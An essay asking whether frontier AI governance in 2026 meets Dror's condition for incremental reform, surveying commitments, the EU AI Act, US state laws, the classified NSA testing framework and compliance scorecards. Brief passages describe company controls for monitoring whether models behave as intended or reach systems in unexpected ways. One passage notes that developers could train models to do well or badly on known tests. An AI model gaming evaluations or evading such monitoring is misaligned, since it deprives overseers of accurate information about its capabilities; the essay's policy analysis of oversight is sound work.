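# Is Present Frontier AI Governance Satisfactory Enough to Build On?

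## Dror's first condition and what it requires

Incrementalism means making policy through small changes to existing policy. Its most famous defence is a 1959 article by the American political scientist Charles Lindblom, "The Science of 'Muddling Through'", whose title also gave incrementalism an unflattering nickname. Bendor (2015) reported in *Incrementalism* that the article had been cited more than 8,400 times and reprinted in over 40 anthologies.

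The governance of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has grown piece by piece. It began in 2023, largely as public promises by frontier developers, the companies that build these models, and now includes some binding law. Anyone who proposes to improve it by adjusting those promises and laws is relying on incrementalism, knowingly or not. In 1964 the Israeli political scientist Yehezkel Dror argued that this is sound only if three conditions hold, the first being that present policy already gives satisfactory results. Whether AI governance meets that condition depends partly on the evidence and partly on what "satisfactory" has to mean for Dror's argument to work.

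### Lindblom's case for small steps

Lindblom argued against an ideal of rational policy-making that most economists of his day took for granted. In this ideal, officials clarify their objectives first, then look for the best means of achieving them, taking every important factor into account. The University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, a teaching summary of Lindblom's 1959 article, contrasts this "root" method with the "branch" method he defended, also called successive limited comparisons. In the branch method, officials compare a few policies close to the present one, choose one, see what happens and compare again.

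The argument starts from two limits on any attempt at a complete overview, which Lindblom (1961) named when he restated the case for economists in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*. People can grasp, calculate and remember only so much, and they have only so much information. Lindblom's example was the United States federal budget, then about $70 billion, whose main document ran to 2,000 pages, with many thousands more pages of committee hearings. Splitting the work among committees helps, but somebody still has to coordinate them, and each committee soon develops its own goals. He thought that for some problems, flipping a coin would be better than attempting a reasoned solution.

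Small changes make such problems manageable. Present policy has a track record, so officials who consider only slight variations on it can ignore what the options have in common and study the differences. They can also treat each choice as one in a series that they can correct later. Small changes also make values easier to weigh. Few people can say in the abstract how much inflation they would accept for a given fall in unemployment, as Lindblom observed, but they can choose between two actual policies that offer slightly different amounts of each.

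The method leaves out a great deal, and Lindblom admitted this openly. His defence was that somebody else will usually speak up for what one official neglects. He imagined a President who plans a highway programme for the sake of national defence, traffic and economic development, and gives no thought to the owners of toll roads or to church attendance. The toll-road authorities make themselves heard in Congress. The churchmen notice years later that too many people are out driving on Sundays, and they look for a remedy then, perhaps without ever connecting the trouble to the highways. (Whether this works when nobody notices the harm, or when the harm is past remedy by then, is a fair question.)

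Officials who disagree about a policy's purpose also need a way to tell a good policy from a bad one. Lindblom's test was whether they agreed on the policy itself. People can agree on a sales tax while wanting it for different reasons, and he saw no virtue in making them settle the reasons first.

All of this relies heavily on present policy for the options and most of the knowledge about them. Dror objected to that reliance.

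### Dror's reply

Dror (1964), in *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?*, conceded a good deal. He thought Lindblom's account closer to reality, and to human nature, than the rational ideal. He described incrementalism as a strategy for making change as safe as possible: since reliable knowledge comes from the past, the only way to move without risk is to carry on in the same direction. He called this good advice, provided that three things are true together:

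1. Present policies give satisfactory results, both to the policymakers and to the social groups that feel the effects, so that marginal changes bring an acceptable rate of improvement.
2. The problems do not change much in nature.
3. The means available for dealing with them stay constant.

Conditions 2 and 3, continuity of problems and continuity of means, matter for a technology that changes as quickly as AI. They are separate from the first condition, though, and a policy could fail them while giving excellent results today. Because Dror required all three at once, meeting the first condition is not enough to justify treating a policy incrementally, though on his account failing it is enough to rule that out.

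Dror also rejected agreement as the test of a good policy. An agreed policy seldom leads to disaster in stable conditions, where everyone has a fair idea of what it will do. When change is large, people may agree on a catastrophic policy out of shared ignorance. Dror pointed to the Pentagon under Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, where civilian analysts examined and rejected decisions that expert officers had endorsed. Agreement should therefore follow an examination of the consequences, not replace it, except in familiar and stable areas of policy. When several companies and governments sign the same AI safety document, they may have achieved something real, but their signatures are evidence of what they could agree on, not of the document's results.

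Part of Dror's complaint was that Lindblom's theory gives administrators a reason to try less hard, because it calls their habits scientific. He argued that organisations already search for as few alternatives as they can get away with, so administrators hardly need protection from too much analysis. That may well be true, but unlike the three conditions, it concerns how officials use the theory rather than whether the theory is right.

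### A level and a rate

Dror's first condition requires that the results of present policy be good enough and that small changes to the policy improve those results acceptably fast. A policy can easily meet one requirement but not the other, and it must meet both to justify making slight adjustments to it.

Small steps are attractive because they keep policy close to something familiar, but the value of this depends on how good the current results are. If a town's rules on factory waste leave its river poisonous, slightly stricter rules will probably leave the river slightly less poisonous. The town has no reason to be pleased with that forecast, even though it can be quite confident of it.

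Bendor found that Lindblom's strategy has almost disappeared as a single package, while its parts, including local search, thrive in computer science and operations research. A program that uses local search tries small changes to its current solution and keeps the ones that help. The simplest form has a well-known weakness: it stops when no small change helps, even if a very different solution would be much better, so the starting point limits how good the result can be. Something similar can happen to a set of rules. If every small amendment would make matters a little worse, careful reformers will stop amending, even if a quite different set of rules would be much better.

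The condition also concerns the rate of improvement. If results today are fine but years of small changes add up to nothing, small steps have not delivered the improvement that was used to justify them. *Lindblom's lament*, a later reassessment, criticises Lindblom for giving little attention to the possibility of doing nothing, and points to research on political institutions and cognitive psychology that helps to explain why the status quo is so hard to change. Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist who criticised incrementalism in 1967, warned instead that small steps can go round in a circle or scatter in several directions, because nothing in the method makes them accumulate. The rate therefore has to be measured by how much results improve, rather than by the number of amendments.

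Level and rate are also connected, and the connection is what gives the condition its bite. Imagine a score for policy results on which 60 counts as satisfactory, and let each year of small changes add 2 points. A policy that scores 50 today gets there in five years. A policy that scores 20 takes twenty. In general the wait is

(satisfactory score − present score) ÷ yearly improvement.

The same yearly revision can be perfectly adequate or close to useless, depending on how good the policy was to begin with. This seems to be the best reading of why Dror joined the two halves of his condition. If people are already satisfied with a policy's results, marginal improvement is fast enough.

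Nobody has a score like this for AI governance, and Dror gave no unit or threshold. He did not say how satisfied the policymakers and the affected groups must be, or what follows if only one of the two is satisfied. The arithmetic also counts a low score as a problem only until the score rises, although some bad results cannot be reversed.

### Three ways to fail, and where AI fits

Dror illustrated the problem with three cases. In developing countries that wanted rapid social and economic progress, the former colonial rulers' policies were plainly not an acceptable base for small changes. In the United States, changing values had made the results of racial segregation unacceptable, so policy had to break with the past despite the risks. Many of the problems that faced the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's programme against the Depression of the 1930s, were so new that policymakers had to depart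 radically from earlier policy.

In the colonial case the results were bad, at least for what the new governments wanted to do. In the case of segregation the results may have been much the same for decades while the judgement of them changed. The people whom segregation harmed had presumably never been satisfied, so whether a policy meets the condition depends heavily on whose satisfaction one counts. The New Deal differs from both cases because there was no earlier policy, and so no results to judge. Dror's point was that incremental change is then impossible, because officials have nothing to change.

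Frontier AI in early 2023 looks most like the New Deal. General laws, such as those on liability and privacy, applied to developers as they did to everyone else. But almost no rules existed specifically for the most capable models, so asking whether existing policy gave satisfactory results would have been almost meaningless.

The first promises, however modest, were therefore not small steps in Lindblom's sense. A policy can be small because it demands little or because it differs little from the policy before it. Lindblom's argument about knowledge supports only the second kind, since it depends on a track record. A promise to test models for dangerous capabilities may demand little of a company, but in 2023 nobody had years of experience with a nearly identical promise to learn from. Etzioni makes a similar point about the American space programme. Congress created a national space agency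 in 1958 with a relatively low budget, but that decision set the direction for the series of "incremental" increases that followed.

By December 2026, newness no longer excuses AI governance from meeting Dror's first condition. The present base, meaning all the promises, agreements and laws that apply to frontier developers, has existed long enough for people to ask what it has produced. If AI governance fails the condition now, it fails as colonial policy did or as segregation did.

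The colonial comparison would fit if the base came from people with other purposes. A promise that a company wrote to show good faith might be a poor foundation for a government that wants to prevent disasters, even if the company kept it fully. The comparison with segregation would fit if the rules still deliver roughly what people wanted from them in 2023, but people have since come to expect more. This failure is harder to spot, because a regulator could check the record every year and find that nothing had become worse. The colonial case seems closer in structure, because so much of the base began as companies' own commitments. But similar origins do not show that the results are bad, and developing countries presumably kept some colonial rules that worked.

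### Lindblom's answers

Lindblom replied to Dror in the same journal volume with *Contexts for Change and Strategy* (1964), and answered his critics again in "Still Muddling, Not Yet Through" (1979). He makes two main arguments against the charge that small steps suit only contented societies.

One of Lindblom's arguments in the 1979 article was that a quick succession of small changes can transform the status quo sooner than an infrequent large reform. Small changes stir up less opposition, so governments can make more of them. On this view, a society with bad policies has good reason to take small steps, provided it takes them often.

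Others have since defended incrementalism along these lines. Pal's *Assessing incrementalism*, which re-examined the theory half a century on, mentions Weiss and Woodhouse (1992) among those who tried to rebut the standard criticisms. Weiss and Woodhouse considered four of these, including conservatism, and doubted that critics had established any of them. But they also thought that scholars had never seriously tried to explain how practitioners could become better at incrementalism. Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think* argues against Dror and Etzioni that someone can favour marginal changes without taking a position on how fast they should come or where they should lead.

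This is logically correct, and it refutes the charge that incrementalists must be conservatives. But if small steps are compatible with any speed and any direction, the method itself doesn't assure progress. Its defenders have to show from the record that the steps in a particular field are fast enough to meet Dror's condition on the rate of improvement, and that they go in the right direction. Etzioni would add that people cannot judge the direction without criteria from outside the incremental method.

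Lindblom conceded in 1979 that the political agenda in Western democracies consists almost entirely of secondary questions, on which many competing groups have a say, though a very unequal one. Fundamental questions rarely reach the agenda, he added, and competition over them fades until it is invisible. This limits the argument from speed, because a government could amend its AI rules every few months and never touch the matters on which the results mainly depend.

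The other part of the defence concerns risk, and it is harder to answer. Dror held that when the results of past policy are undesirable, it is better to accept the risks of a radically new course. But bad results do not show that a radical change would turn out better, and everything Lindblom wrote about the limits of intellect and information applies with more force to a large change than to a small one. Justifying a radical change requires grounds for expecting it to do better than the best available series of small steps. Dror's three examples do not supply any, because he judged the old policies unusable but did not compare what radical and gradual replacements would have achieved.

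*Assessing incrementalism*, however, quotes a 1953 definition by Lindblom and his colleague Robert Dahl on which incrementalism also covers larger adjustments, as long as people know roughly as much about their consequences as about those of existing reality. On this definition, the size of a change matters mainly because people usually know more about small changes. This counts against the incrementalist where people know little about what present policy does, because a small change to it then loses most of that advantage and a larger change may be no more of a gamble.

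### What remains of the condition

Bad results do not by themselves justify a radical departure, contrary to Dror's strongest claim. Evidence that present AI rules give poor results is therefore not enough to show that governments should abandon them.

A weaker claim survives. If results are poor, defenders of small steps must say how quickly those steps will improve them, and the poorer the results, the faster the steps must be. Lindblom's answer about speed implicitly accepts this, since it works only if the steps are in fact fast. Incrementalists must therefore establish the actual pace of AI reform as part of their case.

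Speed also does not help when irreversible damage comes first. Lindblom's policymaker learns from mistakes, but he must still be able to correct them. Small steps may also be harder to reverse than he supposed. According to *Assessing incrementalism*, work on path dependency, the way early choices narrow later ones, has challenged the assumption that governments can easily undo incremental changes. A small change in a rule can have a very large consequence if that rule was the only thing preventing a developer from making a dangerous decision.

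The condition also requires evidence, though Dror did not spell this out. If the reason to stay close to present policy is that people know how it works, they must actually have that knowledge. Results that look satisfactory only because nobody has measured them are no better a starting point for reform than openly poor results, and perhaps a worse one, because fewer people will be looking for the fault.

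Dror's alternative model kept a place for small steps. Policymakers first estimate roughly what to expect from different courses and decide whether to minimise risk or to innovate. If they choose to minimise risk, they should use Lindblom's method. Dror and Lindblom disagreed less about the method than about whether policymakers must first justify using it. In light of the replies, justifying it for frontier AI would mean showing that people know reasonably well what present governance achieves, and that its results are either good enough already or improving fast enough for small steps to close the gap before something irreparable happens.

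## The rules and promises in force for frontier AI

Companies, two US administrations, the European Union and three American states built the ten main layers of rules and promises that now govern frontier AI between July 2023 and September 2026. These layers overlap a good deal. For example, a company may promise one government that it will publish a safety policy and another that it will hire someone to check its controls, and Californian law may then require it to follow the policy it published.

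| Layer | Who is bound | To what | Who checks | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies at first, more later | Test models before release, protect them from theft, report publicly | Nobody in particular | Bad publicity |
| Company safety frameworks, from September 2023 | Each company that publishes one | Test for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards | Mostly the company | Bad publicity, unless a law applies |
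| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 20 companies | Publish a safety framework and keep to it | Nobody in particular | Bad publicity |
| US and UK testing agreements, from 2024 | Companies that sign | Give official testers early access | The testing bodies | No fine or ban |
| EU AI Act, duties from August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents, secure systems | European AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
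| California's SB 53, from January 2026 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, comply with it, report incidents | State Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |
| US testing framework, August 2026 | Companies that take part | Give the government up to 30 days' early access | National Security Agency and others | No penalty in the order behind it |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Six companies | Internal controls, an external auditor, board review | Auditor and board | No penalty |
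| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Much the same as in California | Attorney General and a new state office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315, approved in 2026 | Developers of covered models, and their evaluators | Much the same, plus a compulsory outside evaluation | Outside evaluators and the state | Breach of state law |

### Promises made to governments

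*Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023), a notice from the American standards institute ANSI, lists the first seven signatories of the White House commitments as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their promises included testing new models for dangerous behaviour before release, with help from outsiders, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let a thief run it. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, but nobody is responsible for deciding when that has happened.

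The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at an international summit in May 2024, are narrower and, on paper, much more demanding. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework describing which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep severe risks below thresholds fixed in advance. But each company sets its own thresholds, so two signatories can keep the same promise while accepting quite different risks.

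The newest promise is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies agreed to set up controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, to have an independent auditor assess whether the controls work, and to have a board committee review the results. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed earlier commitments in 2023, did not sign this one.

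Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The accord left open the possibility of making these steps law later. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that "this is a start".

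The September text had no dates. On 3 December the companies accepted some:

- by 31 December 2026, form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls;
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance.

One purpose of the controls is to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline without having been audited. The dates are still an improvement, because outsiders will be able to see in the new year whether six auditors have been hired, whereas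 they could never have told when "robust internal controls" were late.

### The companies' own frameworks

Most of the other rules and promises depend on safety frameworks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and a company first tried it that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025.

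OpenAI's framework shows the usual mechanism, with two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI will not deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well, whether or not it plans a release. An internal group reviews and approves the account of how each kind of harm might occur.

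All twelve companies describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Fewer include the commitments that could cost them more. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, eight set conditions for halting development, and only seven commit to bringing out a model's full capabilities during testing. Without that effort, a test can make a dangerous model look harmless, and the company then applies none of the safeguards that come later in the policy.

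METR recorded whether each element was present, which is a low bar, and the excerpts it collected vary greatly in how firmly they commit the company. Meta wrote that if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk, "we will stop development". xAI's document outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". Cohere's deals mainly with matters such as malware and discriminatory outputs, and contains little about catastrophe. All of these can fairly be called safety frameworks, but a law that requires companies to follow them requires different things of each company.

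### Government access before release

Government bodies in the United States and Britain test frontier models before the public can use them, but neither can demand a model or block its release. The American body, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and by June 2026 it had added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Britain's AI Security Institute also gets early access by agreement with the companies.

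CAISI's independence is also in some doubt. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), by November it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office. This does not show that anyone has altered a test result, but when a tester needs companies' permission to see their models, it is even more important that it can report its findings independently of politicians.

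The government's more ambitious scheme began with Mythos, an Anthropic model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. After Anthropic restricted its release in April 2026, the White House briefly considered some form of review for the most capable models. Tech Policy Press recalled that officials had likened the idea to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines in the United States before anyone may sell them. Trump shelved a draft order in May and signed a revised one on 2 June. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for this sequence:

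1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies maintain classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. A developer can ask whether a model it is building crosses the threshold, and the NSA's director decides whether to designate it a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners".
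3. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences early.

The order includes no approval stage before public release, and it expressly rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or permit. The NSA's threshold determines which models the government would like to see early, and crossing it does not count as failing a test. The purpose is to give defenders a head start on attackers, which is worthwhile but different from keeping unsafe models off the market. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous solely because it could help to make a biological weapon would not meet the threshold.

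The 30 days are a compromise. According to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, the May draft of the order had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry had pushed for 14.

The agencies finished designing the voluntary framework at the start of August, within the 60 days they were given, but did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the framework is unclassified but its tests and thresholds are classified. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to release the framework, and that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies had attended a meeting on 4 August to review the draft. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

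There are good reasons to classify the tests, since a published hacking test could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. Those reasons hardly apply to the procedure, which the government itself saw no need to classify. Yet outsiders cannot tell how many models have gone through the framework or what happened when a test result was alarming. If the reason to prefer small changes is that people know how present policy works, that reason has very little force here.

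A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups called for publication in September. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, added that open-source developers had largely missed the preview that the big companies received. Some of these developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download. Nobody can recall such a model after its release, so early testing matters more for these developers than for most. The framework may still cover their models, since the June order contains no exemption for them.

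Some observers doubt that the scheme is voluntary in practice. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order voluntary in form but stressed how much institutional structure it creates, including the classified tests and the review window. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, listed the same doubt among the open questions in July. Ten days after signing the order, the administration used export controls to bar non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, which gave companies some reason to think that refusing an invitation might be unwise. Such pressure can secure cooperation, but it doesn't set a fixed rule that companies can follow and the public can hold them to.

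### The laws

The EU's AI Act has the widest reach. Its duties for general-purpose models, those that can do many different tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on sale before then have until August 2027 to comply. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine providers, demand information, evaluate a model itself and require a provider to restrict or withdraw it.

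The Act sorts models by the computation used to train them. If a model took more than about 10²³ operations to train, its provider must supply technical documentation and have a copyright policy. If it took more than 10²⁵, or if the AI Office designates the model individually, the provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

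The Act has little detail on how to do any of this. The detail is in the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, which companies may sign to show that they comply. Signatories must bring in outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they cannot find suitable experts. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must still meet the Act's duties and show by other means that it does. This combination of a voluntary code and mandatory duties has probably caused some of the confusion about how binding European rules are.

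California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, although CSIS dates its start a year later. It applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its central sentence, quoted by METR, requires these developers to "write, implement, comply with" and conspicuously publish a safety framework. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, report critical safety incidents to the state and refrain from materially false statements about their compliance. The law protects employees who warn the authorities of catastrophic risks. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That is small for companies of this size, and a public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules might hurt it more.

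The number of companies SB 53 covers is uncertain. CSIS relied on estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed only three models above 10²⁶ operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. About fifteen more were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, where the heavier European duties apply but the Californian ones do not. These are outsiders' estimates, and the companies know the true figures.

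New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025, and lawmakers then amended it to match California's law more closely. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has to obey it yet. An early version would have required outside audits and protected whistleblowers, but both provisions were removed. Illinois's SB 315, which CSIS described in mid-2026 as recently approved, makes outside evaluation compulsory, while California and New York only require developers to disclose whether they used it. The Illinois law is too new to have a track record on compulsory audits.

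All three state laws face federal opposition. The December 2025 executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose laws the administration considers onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter, would require an act of Congress or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with existing federal law. Duball described Congress as still at an impasse at the end of September.

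### What the rules share and where they differ

CSIS compared nine frameworks: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU Code, the Seoul commitments and a legislative proposal from Anthropic. It found that all nine require developers to have a safety framework, publish it (often with parts removed), assess their models' risks and take measures to reduce those risks. Nearly all also require security against theft or unauthorised access, and most require incident reports.

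All nine texts do agree, but that is somewhat less impressive than it sounds. Four of them bind nobody, since one bill was vetoed, two are still pending and Anthropic's text is only a proposal. The nine also did not reach their conclusions independently. CSIS said they converged because the same companies, academics and civil society groups took part in one process after another, and because bills that mirrored industry practice became law while more demanding ones failed. It described the shared measures as the minimum that everyone involved could accept. Dror warned that this kind of agreement does not show that the measures work.

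The frameworks differ much more over which models and harms they cover:

| | EU AI Act and Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Models under the main safety duties | Above 10²⁵ operations, or any that the AI Office designates | Above 10²⁶ operations, from developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Risks | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation, threats to fundamental rights | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, serious crimes with little human control, loss of control |
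| Harm that counts | Includes a single death, serious disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights, serious environmental damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days, by severity | California 15 days, New York 72 hours; 24 hours in both if life is in imminent danger |
| Outside evaluation | Required by the Code, with exceptions | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it |

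The row on harm exaggerates the contrast a little. The European entry lists incidents that a company must report, while the American one defines the catastrophes that a company's safety framework must address. California also requires reports of some smaller events, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The difference is still large. If a model helped to manipulate an election without killing anyone, the company could be in serious trouble under European rules and yet have broken no frontier AI law in California.

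### How much is still voluntary

A developer above the size thresholds that does business in Europe and California cannot opt out of the laws there, and those laws now require much of what companies used to only promise. Six of the ten layers carry no legal penalty of their own, but counting layers makes frontier AI governance look more voluntary than it is. The kind of duty each law imposes matters more than the count.

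Suppose a city wants cleaner restaurant kitchens. It could require owners to display their hygiene rules, to follow whatever rules they display, or to keep every fridge below 5°C. All three requirements would be binding law, but a restaurant with lax rules could meet the first two and still give its customers food poisoning.

Disclosure duties are now the firmest part of existing frontier AI governance. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report incidents on both sides of the Atlantic, and in California they face penalties for lying about their compliance. Disclosure lets outsiders criticise and compare companies' practices, but it changes a company's conduct only if somebody reads the documents and the company cares what they think.

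SB 53 adds a duty for developers to follow their own frameworks, which is a bigger change than the law's light-touch reputation suggests. The state can now take a company to court for breaking what was only a public promise in 2025. The company still writes the framework and can rewrite it, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days, so it may lawfully weaken a commitment it finds inconvenient. The duty may even give companies an incentive to be vague, since it is easier to show that a company breached a precise threshold than a list of procedures it may use. Whether companies have responded this way is an empirical question.

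Companies rarely have a duty to meet a standard set by someone else. The EU comes closest, because the AI Office can decide that a company's risk assessment or safeguards are inadequate, even if the company disagrees. But the Code lets signatories define their own tiers of risk. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached, but no European rule fixes the point at which a biological risk becomes too high. In the United States, the August framework includes an external threshold but attaches no duty to it. Illinois requires an external checker, which is valuable, but the checker holds the company to the company's own rules, not to a new standard.

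Ordinary law holds developers to standards they did not write, usually after harm has occurred. OpenAI, for instance, faces a class action under a California computer-fraud law over a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cases like this may establish how much care a developer owes to others. So far the courts have given little guidance, and Anthropic warned investors in September that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

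The biggest developers must now have a safety framework, publish it and, at least in California, follow it, so it is out of date to call these duties "largely voluntary". The phrase is still roughly right about how safe their models have to be, more so in the United States than in Europe. If California's Attorney General found every company in full compliance with SB 53, the public would learn that the companies had followed their own rules, but not whether those rules were any good.

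## Whether companies keep their safety promises

At its least demanding, Dror's "satisfactory results" means that companies do what they promised. That would not show that frontier AI is safe, since the promises might be too weak. But broken promises would matter a great deal, because SB 53 and similar laws rely heavily on documents that companies write themselves, and because anyone building on current governance would be adding to promises that companies already ignore.

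### Scoring the White House commitments

The most detailed study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers the oldest promises, the eight commitments of 2023. It scored all 16 companies that signed them: the first seven, eight more that joined that September, and Apple, which signed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests, taking the wording of each from the original text. The commitment on model weights, for instance, became three tests: whether the company stores the weights securely, has a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

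Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every test, 480 judgements each, and agreed on 75.6% of them. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and journalism. A company got the point if its own documents showed it had done what it promised.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The averages for the separate commitments vary even more:

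| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Testing models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The abstract gives 17% for the security of model weights. The discrepancy seems to arise because the paper counts Palantir, a data-analysis company, as passing none of the three tests in one place and all three in another. Security has the lowest score either way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each passed two tests, while Meta, Nvidia and at least eight others passed none.

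The best result, for marking AI-generated audio and images, is inflated because half of the companies made no models that produce either, and most of those got full marks anyway. The other half averaged 83.9%, which is still higher than the average for any other commitment.

Companies did best on promises that required little of them. All 16 reported what their models could do, which they would presumably want to advertise anyway. All 16 also passed the test for joining an information-sharing forum, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the test for sharing information with the government, and only they red-teamed for every risk listed in the commitments.

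A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public proof that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. A company could guard its weights very well and reasonably tell nobody, since a full account of its defences would help thieves. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company passed each of the security tests, so the others could probably say more without danger. That is a fair criticism of the companies' silence, but it doesn't show how well the silent companies protect their weights.

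The scoring was also generous in places. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Because some scores were too harsh and others too generous, 53% could be too low or too high as an estimate of promises kept.

Some companies may have scored zero on commitments that never applied to them. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September text covered only models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Strictly speaking, a company that released no such model had no obligations to meet. The researchers scored each company's flagship model at the end of 2024, which is a sensible way to judge whether companies kept to the spirit of their promises but may not show whether they broke the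 exact terms.

A high score doesn't show that a promise changed what the company did. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 44.6%, although both had more than 15 months to act. The researchers suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the first group's business practices. If so, those companies would have done some of what they promised anyway.

Even with all these allowances, outsiders could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised, some 17 months after the first of them signed. This seriously weakens an argument that relies on people knowing how present policy works. It also leaves the companies with the best evidence about their own compliance, and their claims do not always hold up. For example, Meta said it had met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for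 sharing information beyond what was disclosed publicly.

### The AI Safety Index

A more recent scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For this fourth edition, its staff gathered evidence about nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. They also sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

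| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score (A+ = 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

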